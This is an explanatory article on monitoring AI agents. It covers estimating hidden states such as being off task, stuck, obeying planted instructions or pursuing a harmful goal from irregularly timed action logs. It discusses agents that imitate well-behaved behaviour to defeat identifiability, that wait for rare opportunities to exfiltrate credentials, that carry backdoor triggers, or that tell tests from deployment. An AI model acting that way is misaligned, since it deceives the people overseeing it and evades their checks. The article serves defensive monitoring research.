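# Inferring an AI agent's hidden state from irregularly timed logs of its actions

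## What an action log records and how its entries are spaced in time

An AI agent is a large language model equipped with tools that let it run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages in pursuit of a task. Its action log is a timestamped record of its tool calls, commands and messages, and of their results. The people responsible for a deployed agent often have little other information about what it is doing, but the log usually doesn't record what they most want to know, such as whether the agent is still working on the task its user set. They have to infer this from entries that may come a few seconds apart for ten minutes and then stop for the night.

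Statisticians call such a condition a hidden state, or latent state. It isn't recorded, but it affects which actions the agent takes or when it takes them. Control engineers were estimating hidden states from patchy measurements decades before AI agents existed. The textbook example is estimating an aircraft's position from intermittent radar returns. Most of the methods come from control engineering and statistics, but the data are new.

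### The agent loop and its log

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding agent's work into sessions, requests and steps. A session is one continuing conversation, including its accumulated context. Within a session the user makes requests, such as to repair a failing test. For each request, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either a final answer or one or more tool calls. The surrounding software runs the tools and appends their results to the conversation, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. A step is one model call together with the tool calls it produces. The average request in the TraceLab data took about nine model calls and eleven tool calls, though the median request took only two tool calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) reports the same pattern in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026,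 in which users rarely stepped in and each of their messages started an autonomous run of model and tool calls.

A monitor is a program, or sometimes a person, that watches this loop from outside. Here it receives only the log, or part of it, and has no access to the model's internal computations or to the machine on which the agent works.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, both write a log by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, the log contains session details such as the model and its permissions, the user's messages, the text the model shows the user, every tool call with its raw arguments, every tool result, and a timestamp for each event. It also has entries for the model's reasoning, but both products encrypt the text. A monitor can therefore tell that the model reasoned before it acted, and in Codex how many tokens it used to do so, but can't read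 the reasoning.

Some logs include the agent's reasoning text. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's own servers, where anyone can read the logs of public repositories. Those logs include reasoning text alongside the tool calls. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted in to a logging tool, and about 6,600 of them have reasoning traces. A monitor therefore can't count on having the reasoning. Even readable reasoning is an output of the model, so the monitor has to infer the hidden state from it much as it does from the tool calls.

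Action logs also have omissions that get less attention. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) points out that one published set of coding-agent records has no snapshot of the file system at each tool call. The agent could change files through the command line as well as through its editor, so a list of editor calls doesn't establish what was in a file at a given moment. A reader of such a record also can't tell whether the agent wrote a malformed request that way or some layer in between altered it. In the GitHub data, the model is unknown for 25.3% of sessions, and the instructions that started the session are often missing from the session record. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no reliable way to group requests into sessions when they come from customers who build agents on its programming interface. This problem is more basic, because inferring a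 hidden state requires a sequence of actions by one agent, and Anthropic's analysts had to look at those tool calls one at a time.

Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, wanted to replay public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, but the records had no timestamps. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) collects timestamps, but its visual timeline lays out an agent's actions in order without showing the time between them. A timestamp marks when the software logged an event, which may not be when the tool ran. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the logged time between a tool call and its result with the running time the tool reported. The two typically differed by 0.13 seconds, but in one call out of a hundred they differed by 10 seconds or more, perhaps because a command was waiting for approval.

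### From entries to a belief

Since no entry gives the hidden state, a monitor can only have a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has received so far. In an invented example, an agent is either on task or off task. It leaves the task at a rate of 0.1 per hour and returns at 0.4 per hour, so in the long run it spends a fifth of its time off task. It logs 12 actions per hour on task and 4 per hour off task. A simple rule flags 2% of its actions as suspicious when it is on task and 20% when it is off task.

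Suppose the monitor's belief that the agent is off task stands at 20%, and then a flagged action arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For off task the product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and for on task it is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Off task now has 0.04 out of a total of 0.056, or 71%. The flag is ten times likelier from an off-task agent, but the agent was four times likelier to be on task to begin with, so one flag leaves a good deal of doubt. (This counts only the flag. The time at which the action arrived is evidence too, because the agent acts at different rates in the two states.)

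The agent may switch states between observations. To carry its belief across a gap, the time between two successive observations that reach it, the monitor needs an assumption about how states follow one another. The usual assumption is the Markov property, under which the past doesn't help predict the future once the present state is known. An off-task agent is then equally likely to return in the next hour whether it strayed a minute ago or yesterday. If each action also depends only on the state at that moment, the monitor can discard every entry it has processed and keep only its belief.

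Real agents may well violate this assumption. The model rereads a long conversation at every step, so how long it has been off task, and what it did in that time, could easily affect what it does next. The standard fix is to include the relevant history in the state, for example by splitting "off task" into "recently off task" and "long off task", but then there are more states to tell apart with the same data.

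A filter repeats two operations. It predicts across each gap by shifting the belief according to the rates at which the agent switches state, and it corrects the belief at each observation using Bayes' rule. In the example, prediction always moves the belief back towards the long-run 20%. The belief falls from 71% just after the flag to 51% after an hour without observations and 21% after eight hours, provided the monitor ignores any information in the absence of observations. A flag from this morning is much weaker evidence of the agent's current state than a flag from a minute ago, so the monitor has to know how long the gap was.

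### How long the gaps are

The most detailed public figures come from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded 4,265 sessions and about 430,000 tool calls by 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes, in less detail, 11.7 million model requests made over two weeks on a commercial platform whose agents do office work and data analysis as well as coding. Modgil timed only 65 gaps between actions, in a scripted loop with a small, fast model.

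| Source | Interval | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool call to result (above zero) | 0.3 s | 13.6 s | 3.6 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | Model generating output | 5.7 s | 22.2 s | 1.4 min |
| Zhu and colleagues | Waiting for a human (above zero) | 1.4 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 h |
| Zheng and colleagues | Start of one model request to the next, in a tool loop | 8.3 s | 51.5 s | not given |
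| Zheng and colleagues | Start of one user-started task to the next, same session | 82 s | not given | 8.1 h |
| Modgil | One action to the next | 1.5 s | 2.3 s | longest: 15.9 s |

Averages are almost useless for describing the typical gap between entries. In the TraceLab data, the mean wait for a human is 46.7 minutes, more than twice the 90th percentile, because a few sessions that developers left open for hours or days account for most of the waiting time. Waiting for humans takes up 92.3% of all session time. Tool call durations are also skewed, though on a smaller scale. Calls longer than a minute make up 4% of calls but 85% of tool time.

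The TraceLab sample consists of coding agents that researchers used in their own daily work, and TraceLab warns that results may differ for other organisations and kinds of agent. Data from the commercial platform suggest that the general pattern holds more widely, with steps in a loop seconds apart and some gaps between tasks lasting many hours. Medians elsewhere are probably higher than Modgil's, because large models that reason at length take longer over each step.

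Anthropic reports that Claude Code works without a person for a median of about 45 seconds per turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Baumann and colleagues report a 99.9th percentile of almost an hour.

Agents that don't write code space their actions unevenly in other ways. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. *Form Without Function* (2026) pooled 545,833 gaps between the actions of its 100 most active agents and tested whether they follow an exponential distribution, as they would if every agent acted at random moments at the same constant rate. The gaps don't fit that distribution. About a quarter are shorter than a second, and long idle periods separate the bursts. Pooling weakens the test a little, since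 agents that each act at random but at different rates would also fail it. But some agents would have to act about once a second, around the clock, to produce so many sub-second gaps that way. The two-state example simplifies this by assuming steady rates of 12 or 4 actions an hour.

Some of the unevenness comes from daily rhythm. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that none of the 20 most active Moltbook agents it examined spread its actions evenly over the day, and several packed them into windows of two to six hours. People also cause some of the unevenness. Many Moltbook agents wake on a timer, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) proposes that regular gaps between actions indicate an agent running on its timer, while irregular gaps indicate a human prompting it. It divides the standard deviation of an agent's gaps by their mean and classes values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above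 1 as human-prompted. This is plausible, but a separate classification by the content of the posts showed no significant association with the timing classes, so the cut-offs lack independent support. There is better evidence that people act irregularly. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a long line of work on email, phone calls and text messages in which very long gaps are far more common than random timing would produce.

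### Four reasons for a gap

A gap in what the monitor receives can mean that the agent took no action. It may be waiting for a slow test suite, a person's answer or its next scheduled run. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 35.8% of tasks start automatically, and most of the recurring ones run at least every half hour. After an agent there asked its user a question, the next model request typically followed 47 seconds later, but in 1% of cases it took 25 minutes or more. In 12% of tasks that run as a simple chain of requests, a single pause takes up more than half of the task's duration.

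A gap in the log can also mean that the agent acted but the monitor was set not to record the action. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank. They recommend selective logging and closer monitoring where the stakes are high, and cite network security, where analysts settled for recording perhaps one packet in a thousand. Recording a smaller share of actions makes the average gap proportionally longer. If a monitor records a random tenth of the actions in the two-state example, the average gap for an on-task agent rises from 5 minutes to 50.

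Records can also be missing. Richards and colleagues kept sessions in their dataset even when they could find no log for them, so those sessions appear with no entries, even though an agent may have taken many actions. In a company, someone else may have the missing records because, as Srikumar and Nguyen note, the data are spread over several parties who don't share them.

Some records also arrive late. The logging tool behind SWE-chat stores session transcripts in checkpoints that it links to code commits. A monitor that read those checkpoints would get a batch of entries at once, some of them well out of date.

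These causes can leave identical gaps that justify different conclusions. If the monitor samples on a schedule fixed in advance, the gap carries no information about the agent. If the agent fell silent, the gap may carry a lot of information, because in the example an off-task agent acts only a third as often. If a record was lost, the conclusion depends on whether the loss was related to what the agent was doing. A late record is evidence about an earlier state, which the agent may have left since.

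### Why a fixed time grid fits badly

Many standard time series methods assume measurements at equal intervals. Cutting the log into bins of equal length would meet that assumption, but it is hard to find a length that works. With one-second bins, a human wait at TraceLab's 99th percentile becomes about 50,000 empty bins in a row, while more than half of the tool latencies are shorter than one bin. Ten-minute bins leave fewer empty bins, but an agent that starts a model request every 8.3 seconds puts about 70 requests into each. If the agent reads a password file and opens a network connection within the same bin, the order of the two actions is lost.

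It is also a mistake to treat every empty bin as an observation of inactivity. The agent may have been idle, but if a record was lost or is still on its way, the bin should be treated as missing data. Bins also break up bursts, at least in models that treat each bin as independent of its neighbours. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) found that a model of this kind failed to reproduce the short-term dependence behind cascades of email. That work was about generating realistic traffic rather than monitoring it, but a monitor that treats bins as independent would leave out the same dependence.

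The opposite shortcut is to ignore the clock and advance the model by one step per log entry. Engineers call this sample time, as opposed to wall-clock time, which counts elapsed seconds. This shortcut treats a gap of 0.3 seconds the same as a gap of 13.9 hours. In the two-state example, an on-task agent has about a one in 120,000 chance of leaving its task at some point during the short gap and a 75% chance during the long one.

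Modgil shows how much the choice can matter by replaying 20 recorded debugging runs through a monitor whose score rises with signs of trouble and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. Only the artificial interval between actions changed between replays. At intervals of one second or less, the score crossed the alarm threshold in all 20 runs and stayed above it. At one minute it crossed in one run, and at 150 seconds or more in none. A counter that ran in sample time raised identical alarms at every interval, but an overnight pause would not have changed its output either.

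Using wall-clock time therefore does not correct a monitor that the designer has tuned for the wrong pace. It does allow a model stated in rates per hour instead of probabilities per step, which can make predictions for a gap of any length.

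## What the hidden state can be, and when actions reveal it

A filter runs the same calculation whatever its states stand for. The designer supplies the states, the rates of switching between them and an emission model, which gives the probability of each kind of action in each state. The designer also has to decide what the states mean and check whether the log contains any evidence about them. In the two-state example, "off task" could mean that the agent is repeating steps without making progress or that it is carrying out a stranger's orders.

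### Six conditions a monitor might want to infer

The phase of work is the easiest hidden state to infer. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that cycle through searching, editing and executing, using different tools in each phase. A person reading the log can usually label the phase of every step. Designers can then check a monitor against those labels, which serve as ground truth, an independent record of the true state.

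An agent is stuck if it keeps acting without getting closer to finishing. The usual sign is repetition, but an agent that reruns a test after each of ten small fixes may be making steady progress. A better way to establish whether an agent is stuck at a given moment would be to save its conversation and files, restart from there many times and count how often it finishes. Because this takes many extra runs, researchers tend to use the outcome of the original run instead. Cho and colleagues built a monitor that flags runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, when their actions become repetitive. On average, it flagged a run about a third of the way through. It caught 95.5% of failing runs (recall), and 85.9% of the runs it flagged did fail (precision). But 84.3% of all runs failed, so it must have flagged about 94% of them. Flagging every run would have scored slightly higher on F1, which combines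 recall and precision (0.914 against 0.904).

Reliability is the probability that the agent succeeds at the next task of a given kind. One success or failure is weak evidence of it, so ground truth is again a success rate over repeated attempts from the same starting point. In the log, low reliability appears as failed tests, error messages and corrections from the user. An unreliable agent isn't necessarily stuck, since it may deliver wrong answers promptly.

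Outsiders sometimes plant text in a web page, file or email, hoping that an agent will read it and obey. Testers who plant such an instruction themselves know when the agent read it, and they can rerun the session without the text to see which actions it caused. Nobody has that comparison in deployment, but the log may show calls that the user's task doesn't need, such as an upload of credentials, perhaps mixed in with normal work.

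A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions tend to bring about across many situations. Developers can train a test model to pursue a goal of their choosing, but an ordinary deployed model comes with no record of its goals. The log helps distinguish two goals only where they favour different actions. If a goal stays fixed for the whole deployment, the generator (the matrix of rates at which the state switches) is all zeros, and evidence doesn't weaken with age as it does in the two-state example.

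Finally, an agent may act on a false belief about its environment, for example that a live database is a disposable copy. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) points out that an agent acting optimally on a false belief will look irrational to an observer who knows the facts. Testers can produce a known false belief by giving the agent a misleading file. If an agent deletes the live database, that one action doesn't show whether it had a harmful goal or a false belief. Correcting the belief and watching whether the agent tries again would be much more informative.

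### When no filter can tell two states apart

The standard way to write down any of these conditions is a hidden Markov model, in which the state has the Markov property and each observation depends only on the current state. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) defines two such models as equivalent if they give every possible sequence of observations, of any length, the same probability. No monitor can tell which of two equivalent models produced a log. For two hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule gives

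odds after the log = odds before the log × P(log | A) / P(log | B).

If the fraction is always 1, the odds never change. Other kinds of detector have the same limit, because any alarm is a function of the log. If the log has the same distribution under A and B, the alarm goes off as often for the harmless agent as for the harmful one, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

The comparison has to cover whole sequences of actions, because two states can look identical for a while before they lead to different actions. For example, an agent may read files both at the start of a task and as a final check. Whether a monitor can tell states apart also depends on what the log records. Suppose the off-task agent in the two-state example drew flags on only 2% of its actions, like the on-task agent. A monitor could then tell the two states apart only by how often the agent acts, so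 it would need timestamps.

A designer with two fully specified models can check whether they are equivalent before deploying anything. According to *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015), algorithms based on linear algebra do this in polynomial time, so the check stays manageable as the number of states grows. *Equivalence of Hidden Markov Models with Continuous Observations* (2020) extends the check to continuous observations, such as durations.

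Even models that aren't equivalent may be impossible to tell apart from a single log. Suppose that agent A opens 60% of its sessions by reading the project's instructions, agent B opens 40% of its sessions that way, and the two behave identically afterwards. Given thousands of sessions from one of them, you can tell which agent it is by counting how often it opens that way. With only one session, the opening shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, and the rest of the session adds no information, however long it runs. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can also decide whether one sequence is enough to tell two models apart.

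Several theorems give conditions under which the data determine the model. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under its conditions, the distribution of three consecutive observations determines the switching probabilities and the emission model, apart from the names of the states. The two-state example shows why consecutive observations help. About 3.4% of all logged actions carry a flag, and that share alone would fit a one-state agent with a 3.4% flag rate equally well. But the agent stays off task for 2.5 hours at a time on average, so the flags come in clusters, which a single state can't explain.

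*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) proves that, under its own assumptions, the observations also determine the number of states. Its formula requires the joint distribution of 11 consecutive observations to establish that a model has two states rather than one, and of 36 to establish that it has three rather than fewer. These results apply when the distributions are known exactly, but a finite log gives only estimates.

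*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) refers to a set of parameter values on which identifiability might fail. A generic guarantee allows for such exceptions as long as the set has measure zero, which means that randomly drawn parameters would practically never fall in it. That is reassuring when the process has no reason to hide its state. But an agent that imitates a well-behaved agent deliberately matches that agent's emission probabilities, which puts its parameters in the exceptional set.

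### An agent that waits for a rare opportunity

An agent with a harmful goal might behave exactly like a normal agent until it gets a chance to copy credentials to an outside server unnoticed. Before that, nothing in the log distinguishes the two. They still aren't equivalent, because logs that contain such a chance have different probabilities under each agent.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses a model whose outputs match a safe model's except on trigger inputs, which make up a fraction ε of test inputs. If the inputs are independent, the tester needs 1/ε of them on average to reach the first trigger. The chance of meeting no trigger in m inputs is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so ln(1/η)/ε inputs are enough to meet one with probability at least 1 − η.

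Suppose that one action in 10,000 gives the agent an opportunity to pursue the harmful goal. The monitor must then observe about 30,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one opportunity, which takes roughly three and a half months at 12 actions an hour. If the monitor starts with a 10% belief that the agent has the harmful goal, 1,000 clean actions lower that belief only to 9.1%, and 30,000 lower it to 0.55%. These estimates assume that an agent with the goal takes every opportunity. If it takes one in ten, the monitor needs ten times as many actions for the same evidence.

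Tests before deployment can be even less informative, because triggers may be much rarer in the tests than in use. Suppose triggers make up a fraction δ of deployment inputs and a fraction ε of test inputs, and let L be how much more harm the model does on triggers than on other inputs. Srivastava proves that any estimate of the deployment risk from m random test inputs has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. If triggers make up half of deployment inputs but one in 10,000 test inputs, and L is as large as possible, the worst-case expected error after a thousand test inputs is at least 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

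Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers. The lower bound on their error is weak, never more than ε/4, because triggers in the proof's construction are on average as rare in deployment as in testing. To get a large difference against such testers, the paper has to assume a cryptographic trigger that nobody can find without a secret key. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model might have such a key, but it is much less clear that a goal learned during ordinary training would have this kind of trigger.

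The people who run an agent can sometimes raise ε by staging opportunities. If decoys raise it to one in 100, about 300 actions give the same 95% chance. This works only if the agent believes the decoys are real, and Srivastava cites evidence that models can tell evaluation from deployment. Another option is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal computations, but a monitor that receives only the action log can't use one. In Srivastava's analysis, the number of samples a probe needs doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in the tests, partly because the analysis also allows samples from deployment.

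### Why "state 2" has no meaning of its own

Designers rarely know the switching rates and emission probabilities in advance, so they estimate them from logs. The fitting software numbers the states arbitrarily. Papastamoulis (2015) explains in *label.switching* that the probability of the data stays the same when the states swap labels along with all their parameters. In the two-state example, one fit might return a state 1 with a 2% flag rate that the agent leaves at 0.1 per hour. Another fit to the same log might return the same model with the numbers swapped, so that state 1 has a 20% flag rate and the agent leaves it at 0.4 per hour. Three states can be numbered in six ways, and five states in 120.

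Statisticians call this label switching. It causes the most trouble in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that expresses uncertainty by drawing thousands of plausible sets of parameters. If the numbering flips back and forth between draws, averaging over them gives both states a flag rate near 11%, which describes neither. Papastamoulis's software offers eight algorithms for numbering the states consistently across draws. In one case study, *Hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2024) uses the simpler remedy of always numbering the states in order of their means.

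Once the states are in order, "state 2" can reliably refer to the state with more flags, but that state still may not mean the agent is off task. Fitting favours the states that best explain the whole log, and the biggest contrast in the log may be one that nobody is worried about. If an agent spends half the week on security reviews, where it has good reason to open password files, a two-state fit could easily separate security reviews from everything else. The filter would then accurately track whether the agent is doing a security review rather than whether it is off task.

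To find out, a designer needs labelled runs, such as sessions in which testers planted an instruction at a known moment. State 2 should become probable soon after the agent takes up the instruction. The labelled set must also include sessions of innocent security work, in which state 2 should stay improbable. None of these runs should be used to fit the model, or the check will overstate the model's accuracy.

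### States that researchers have fitted

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable Linux machines to test their security. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per run. A language model sorted the raw commands and outputs into categories, merged categories that meant the same thing, and then rewrote each run as a sequence of category pairs. For example, a command that lists the user's administrator rights might lead to an output in the category "exploitable".

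An algorithm called Alergia then turned the sequences into a Markov chain. It arranges all the runs for one machine in a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then merges branches whose continuations look statistically alike. Two points in a run can therefore count as different states even after the same action, if what tends to follow them differs.

One machine's chain had 57 states and another's had 41. Twenty runs of at most 20 turns give no more than 400 steps, or about seven per state in the larger chain, so many of the individual probabilities must be rough. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues still found the chains useful for guiding weaker language models, by tracking the current state and suggesting one action at a time. With this guidance, one small model's success rate rose from 1 run in 60 to 23 in 60, and another's from 3 to 17. The guidance also included measures against repetition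 and dead ends, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from tracking the state.

Cho and colleagues used a much simpler construction on twelve public datasets. They reduced each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool it called, and merged all points that came right after the same activity into one state. With a starting state added, this gives between 7 and 43 states, depending on the dataset. These states aren't hidden, because the log shows the last activity. As Cho and colleagues say, the result is practically the same, for predicting the next step, as a table of which activity follows which.

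They then trained a classifier to predict failure from features such as how often a run visited each state and how improbable its transitions were. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier scored 0.94 on a set of simulated telecom support conversations and 0.80 on SWE-agent.

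Their prediction results also suggest that the next activity depends on more than the last one. On SWE-agent, uncertainty about the next activity averaged 1.07 bits given only the last activity, and 0.69 bits for a model that used the last seven. A hidden state could explain the drop, but a longer memory of visible events would explain it just as well. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) clusters the steps of agent runs into states such as "plan" and "tool result". Before anyone uses a chain fitted to these states, the paper requires a test of how much history the next step depends on and a check that the chain reproduces how long runs take to reach their outcome.

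Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted a hidden Markov model with reliability as the hidden state. They used benchmark questions rather than agent logs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of tasks, with reading comprehension in one continuous conversation and programming in another, and recorded only whether each answer was right. The Markov model runs in sample time, taking one step per task.

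For Claude's reading tasks, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The estimated switching probabilities imply average stays of about 45, 21 and 16 tasks. The evidence that Claude has such good and bad spells is slight. The researchers fitted each version on the first 70% of the tasks and scored its predictions on the rest. The three-state version gave those later outcomes only about 1.24 times the probability that a version without hidden states gave them. On artificial data with a persistent hidden state, the relative improvement in the score was about ten times as large, so the method can detect a strong state when there is one.

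The paper also shuffles the tasks, which should destroy any good and bad spells, and fits three states again. The uncertainty interval for reliability was 0.218 wide before the shuffle and 0.228 after it. Because the interval stayed wide, its width probably comes more from the three-state model than from any real dependence in Claude's answers. The paper instead interprets its wide intervals as a sign that ignoring dependence between tasks makes reliability estimates overconfident.

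Zhu, Katt and Kaski tried to jointly infer an agent's hidden memory limit and the false beliefs that result from it. Their agents were simulated and contained no language model. Each had to look at an object in one room of a small maze and then walk to the matching exit. At every step, it had a fixed probability of forgetting what it had seen. Agents with good memory looked once and left. More forgetful agents stayed to look again or came back to check, and agents with no memory guessed.

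The inference used sequential Monte Carlo (also known as particle filtering), which represents a belief as a large set of weighted guesses. Each guess at the forgetting rate had its own set of guesses about what the agent remembered at that moment. After every action, the method increased the weight of guesses under which that action was likely. Within 100 steps, the average error in the forgetting rate fell to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the weight was at first split between 0.4 and 0.6, because both rates lead to similar behaviour for a while, but it later settled on 0.4.

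Of these studies, only this one checked its inferences about individual agents against a known hidden condition, though under ideal circumstances. The filter had the exact rules of the maze, the correct form of forgetting and a precomputed policy for every forgetting rate. For an LLM agent, someone would first have to work out how its actions depend on what it takes to be true, perhaps by running it many times with different facts in its context.

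### Does a fitted state describe the agent?

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues claim that their method can infer latent states of an agent's decision-making. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call their states "data-driven statistical constructs" and deny that these are internal states of the language model. The difference matters because a state that corresponds to something in the agent has a good chance of carrying over to new tasks and tools, while a summary of past behaviour may fail as soon as the tools change.

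Lymperopoulos and Scheutz (2024), in *Oh, Now I See What You Want*, give a good argument for positing internal states. A customer at a bakery buys strudel on some mornings and baklava on others, although both are always available and fresh. An observer can treat the choice as random or suppose that the customer is in one of two internal states. Supposing two states is worthwhile if it helps the observer predict other behaviour, such as that the customer sits down for coffee after buying strudel but leaves after buying baklava, or what the customer will order in a restaurant the observer has never seen. Lymperopoulos and Scheutz built an algorithm that adds an internal state when an agent departs from its established behaviour in a familiar situation, and tested it on agents in a simple grid world. But they hold that such a state can only be interpreted functionally, by what the agent does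 while in that state.

The argument is stronger in one respect for LLM agents. A language model's next output depends on its fixed weights, the text in its context and chance. If two copies of the same model keep behaving differently in what looks like the same situation, the difference has to come from their contexts or from the files and tools around them. A fitted state that predicts this difference therefore corresponds to something that affects the agent, even if that cause is only an hour-old error message still in the conversation.

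By contrast, Cho and colleagues found that one automaton perfectly replayed the runs of four different language models on customer-service tasks. They conclude that the structure owes more to the harness (the tools, prompts and tasks around the model) than to the model itself. The perfect replay is weak evidence, because they built that automaton from the runs of all four models and it contains the common transitions of each. Stronger evidence is that automata built separately for each model shared 80–92% of their main transitions. Failure predictors trained on one model also worked on another, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.88 on the model they were trained on. The drop suggests that the models differ in ways that matter for failure.

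A good fit also can't show that an agent has exactly three states, because a model with more states can always generate the same observations. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn against interpreting their three states that way.

For LLM agents, the view that fitted states are summaries has the better evidence so far. None of the studies of language models set a hidden condition by experiment and then checked whether the fitted state changed with it. A test would be simple to design. Testers could give an agent a misleading file at a known moment, correct it later, and check whether the fitted state changes each time. They could then repeat the test with a different model in the same harness. A monitor used only on the tasks and tools of its labelled runs doesn't need the result, because an alarm only requires a summary that predicts the labels.

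## Tracking a hidden mode between irregular observations

Once a designer has chosen a set of states, the monitor needs a rule for updating its belief about the current state over a gap of any length. The standard rule comes from the continuous-time hidden Markov model. *Efficient Learning and Decoding of the Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Model* (Liu, Moreno and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a hidden Markov model in which state changes and observations can both happen at any time. The paper applies the model to medical records, where patients see a doctor at irregular intervals and each measurement is a noisy sign of an unobserved disease stage. An agent's log has the same structure, with actions in place of visits.

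### The generator, the gap and the update

The model needs an initial belief, an emission model and a generator matrix Q. For two different states i and j, the entry in row i and column j of Q is the rate at which an agent in state i switches to state j. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state, so every row adds up to zero. The time an agent stays in a state is exponentially distributed, with an average of one divided by the rate of leaving. In the two-state example, the average stay is 10 hours on task and 2.5 hours off task.

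Cutting a gap of length Δ into many short slices of length d lets us turn rates into probabilities. Within one slice, the agent switches from i to j with a probability of about d times the rate, so the slice's transition matrix is approximately I + Qd, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying the slices' matrices approximates the matrix for the whole gap, and as the slices shrink, the product approaches the matrix exponential exp(QΔ). Its entry for i and j is the probability that an agent in state i at the start of the gap is in state j at the end, whatever it did in between.

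| Agent starts | Q, to on task | Q, to off task | On task one hour later | Off task one hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On task | −0.1 | 0.1 | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Off task | 0.4 | −0.4 | 31.5% | 68.5% |

During a long gap, an agent can leave its task and return, so the chance that it left at some point is higher than the chance that it is off task at the end. Over six hours, an agent that starts on task has a 45% chance of leaving at some point but only a 19% chance of being off task at the end.

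The filter's calculation at each observation is called the forward recursion. Let b be the belief after the previous observation, written as a row of probabilities with one entry per state. When an observation o arrives after a gap Δ, the filter computes

predicted belief: b̃ = b exp(QΔ)

normaliser: c = Σ b̃(s) p(o | s), summed over all states s

new belief: b(s) = b̃(s) p(o | s) / c

Here p(o | s) comes from the emission model. The normaliser c makes the new belief add up to one, and it is also the model's probability for this observation before it arrived. Multiplying the values of c for a whole log gives the likelihood of the log, which designers use to fit and compare models. After several thousand actions, this product would become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so programs add the logarithms of the c values instead.

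Mews, Langrock and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum approximate likelihood estimation of general continuous-time state-space models*, write the same likelihood as a product of matrices, one for each gap and one for each observation. For T observations and m states, they say this takes on the order of T·m² operations, compared with T·m^T for adding up every possible history of states. For 100 actions and two states, that is a few hundred operations instead of about 10^32.

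Liu and colleagues assume that the observation times are independent of the states, so the timing of an action gives no evidence about the agent's state and can be ignored. This assumption is false in the two-state example, where an off-task agent acts a third as often, but leaving out the evidence from periods without actions makes the arithmetic short enough to do by hand.

### One flag after three different gaps

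With two states, the prediction step reduces to one formula. If the belief in "off task" is b at the start of a gap of Δ hours, then at the end it is

0.2 + (b − 0.2) e^(−0.5Δ).

The belief's distance from the 20% base rate shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per hour, the sum of the two switching rates, so it halves every 83 minutes.

Suppose a person has just checked on the agent, and the monitor's estimated probability that the agent is off task is 2%. (Unflagged actions alone wouldn't bring the probability that low. If one arrives every five minutes, the probability settles near 3.2%, where each unflagged action lowers it by as much as it rises towards the base rate between actions.) The next action is flagged, which is ten times as likely if the agent is off task as if it is on task.

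| Gap before the flagged action | Belief just before the flag | Belief just after it | Same flag in a model that ignores gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.7% | 22% | 22% |
| 1 hour | 9.1% | 50% | 22% |
| 6 hours | 19.1% | 70% | 22% |

After an hour, drift alone has raised the belief to 9.1%, or odds of about 1 to 10. The flag multiplies the odds by ten, which makes them even. It multiplies them by ten in every row, and the beliefs differ because the person's check goes out of date. After a very long gap, the check no longer matters, and the flag raises the belief from the base rate to 71%.

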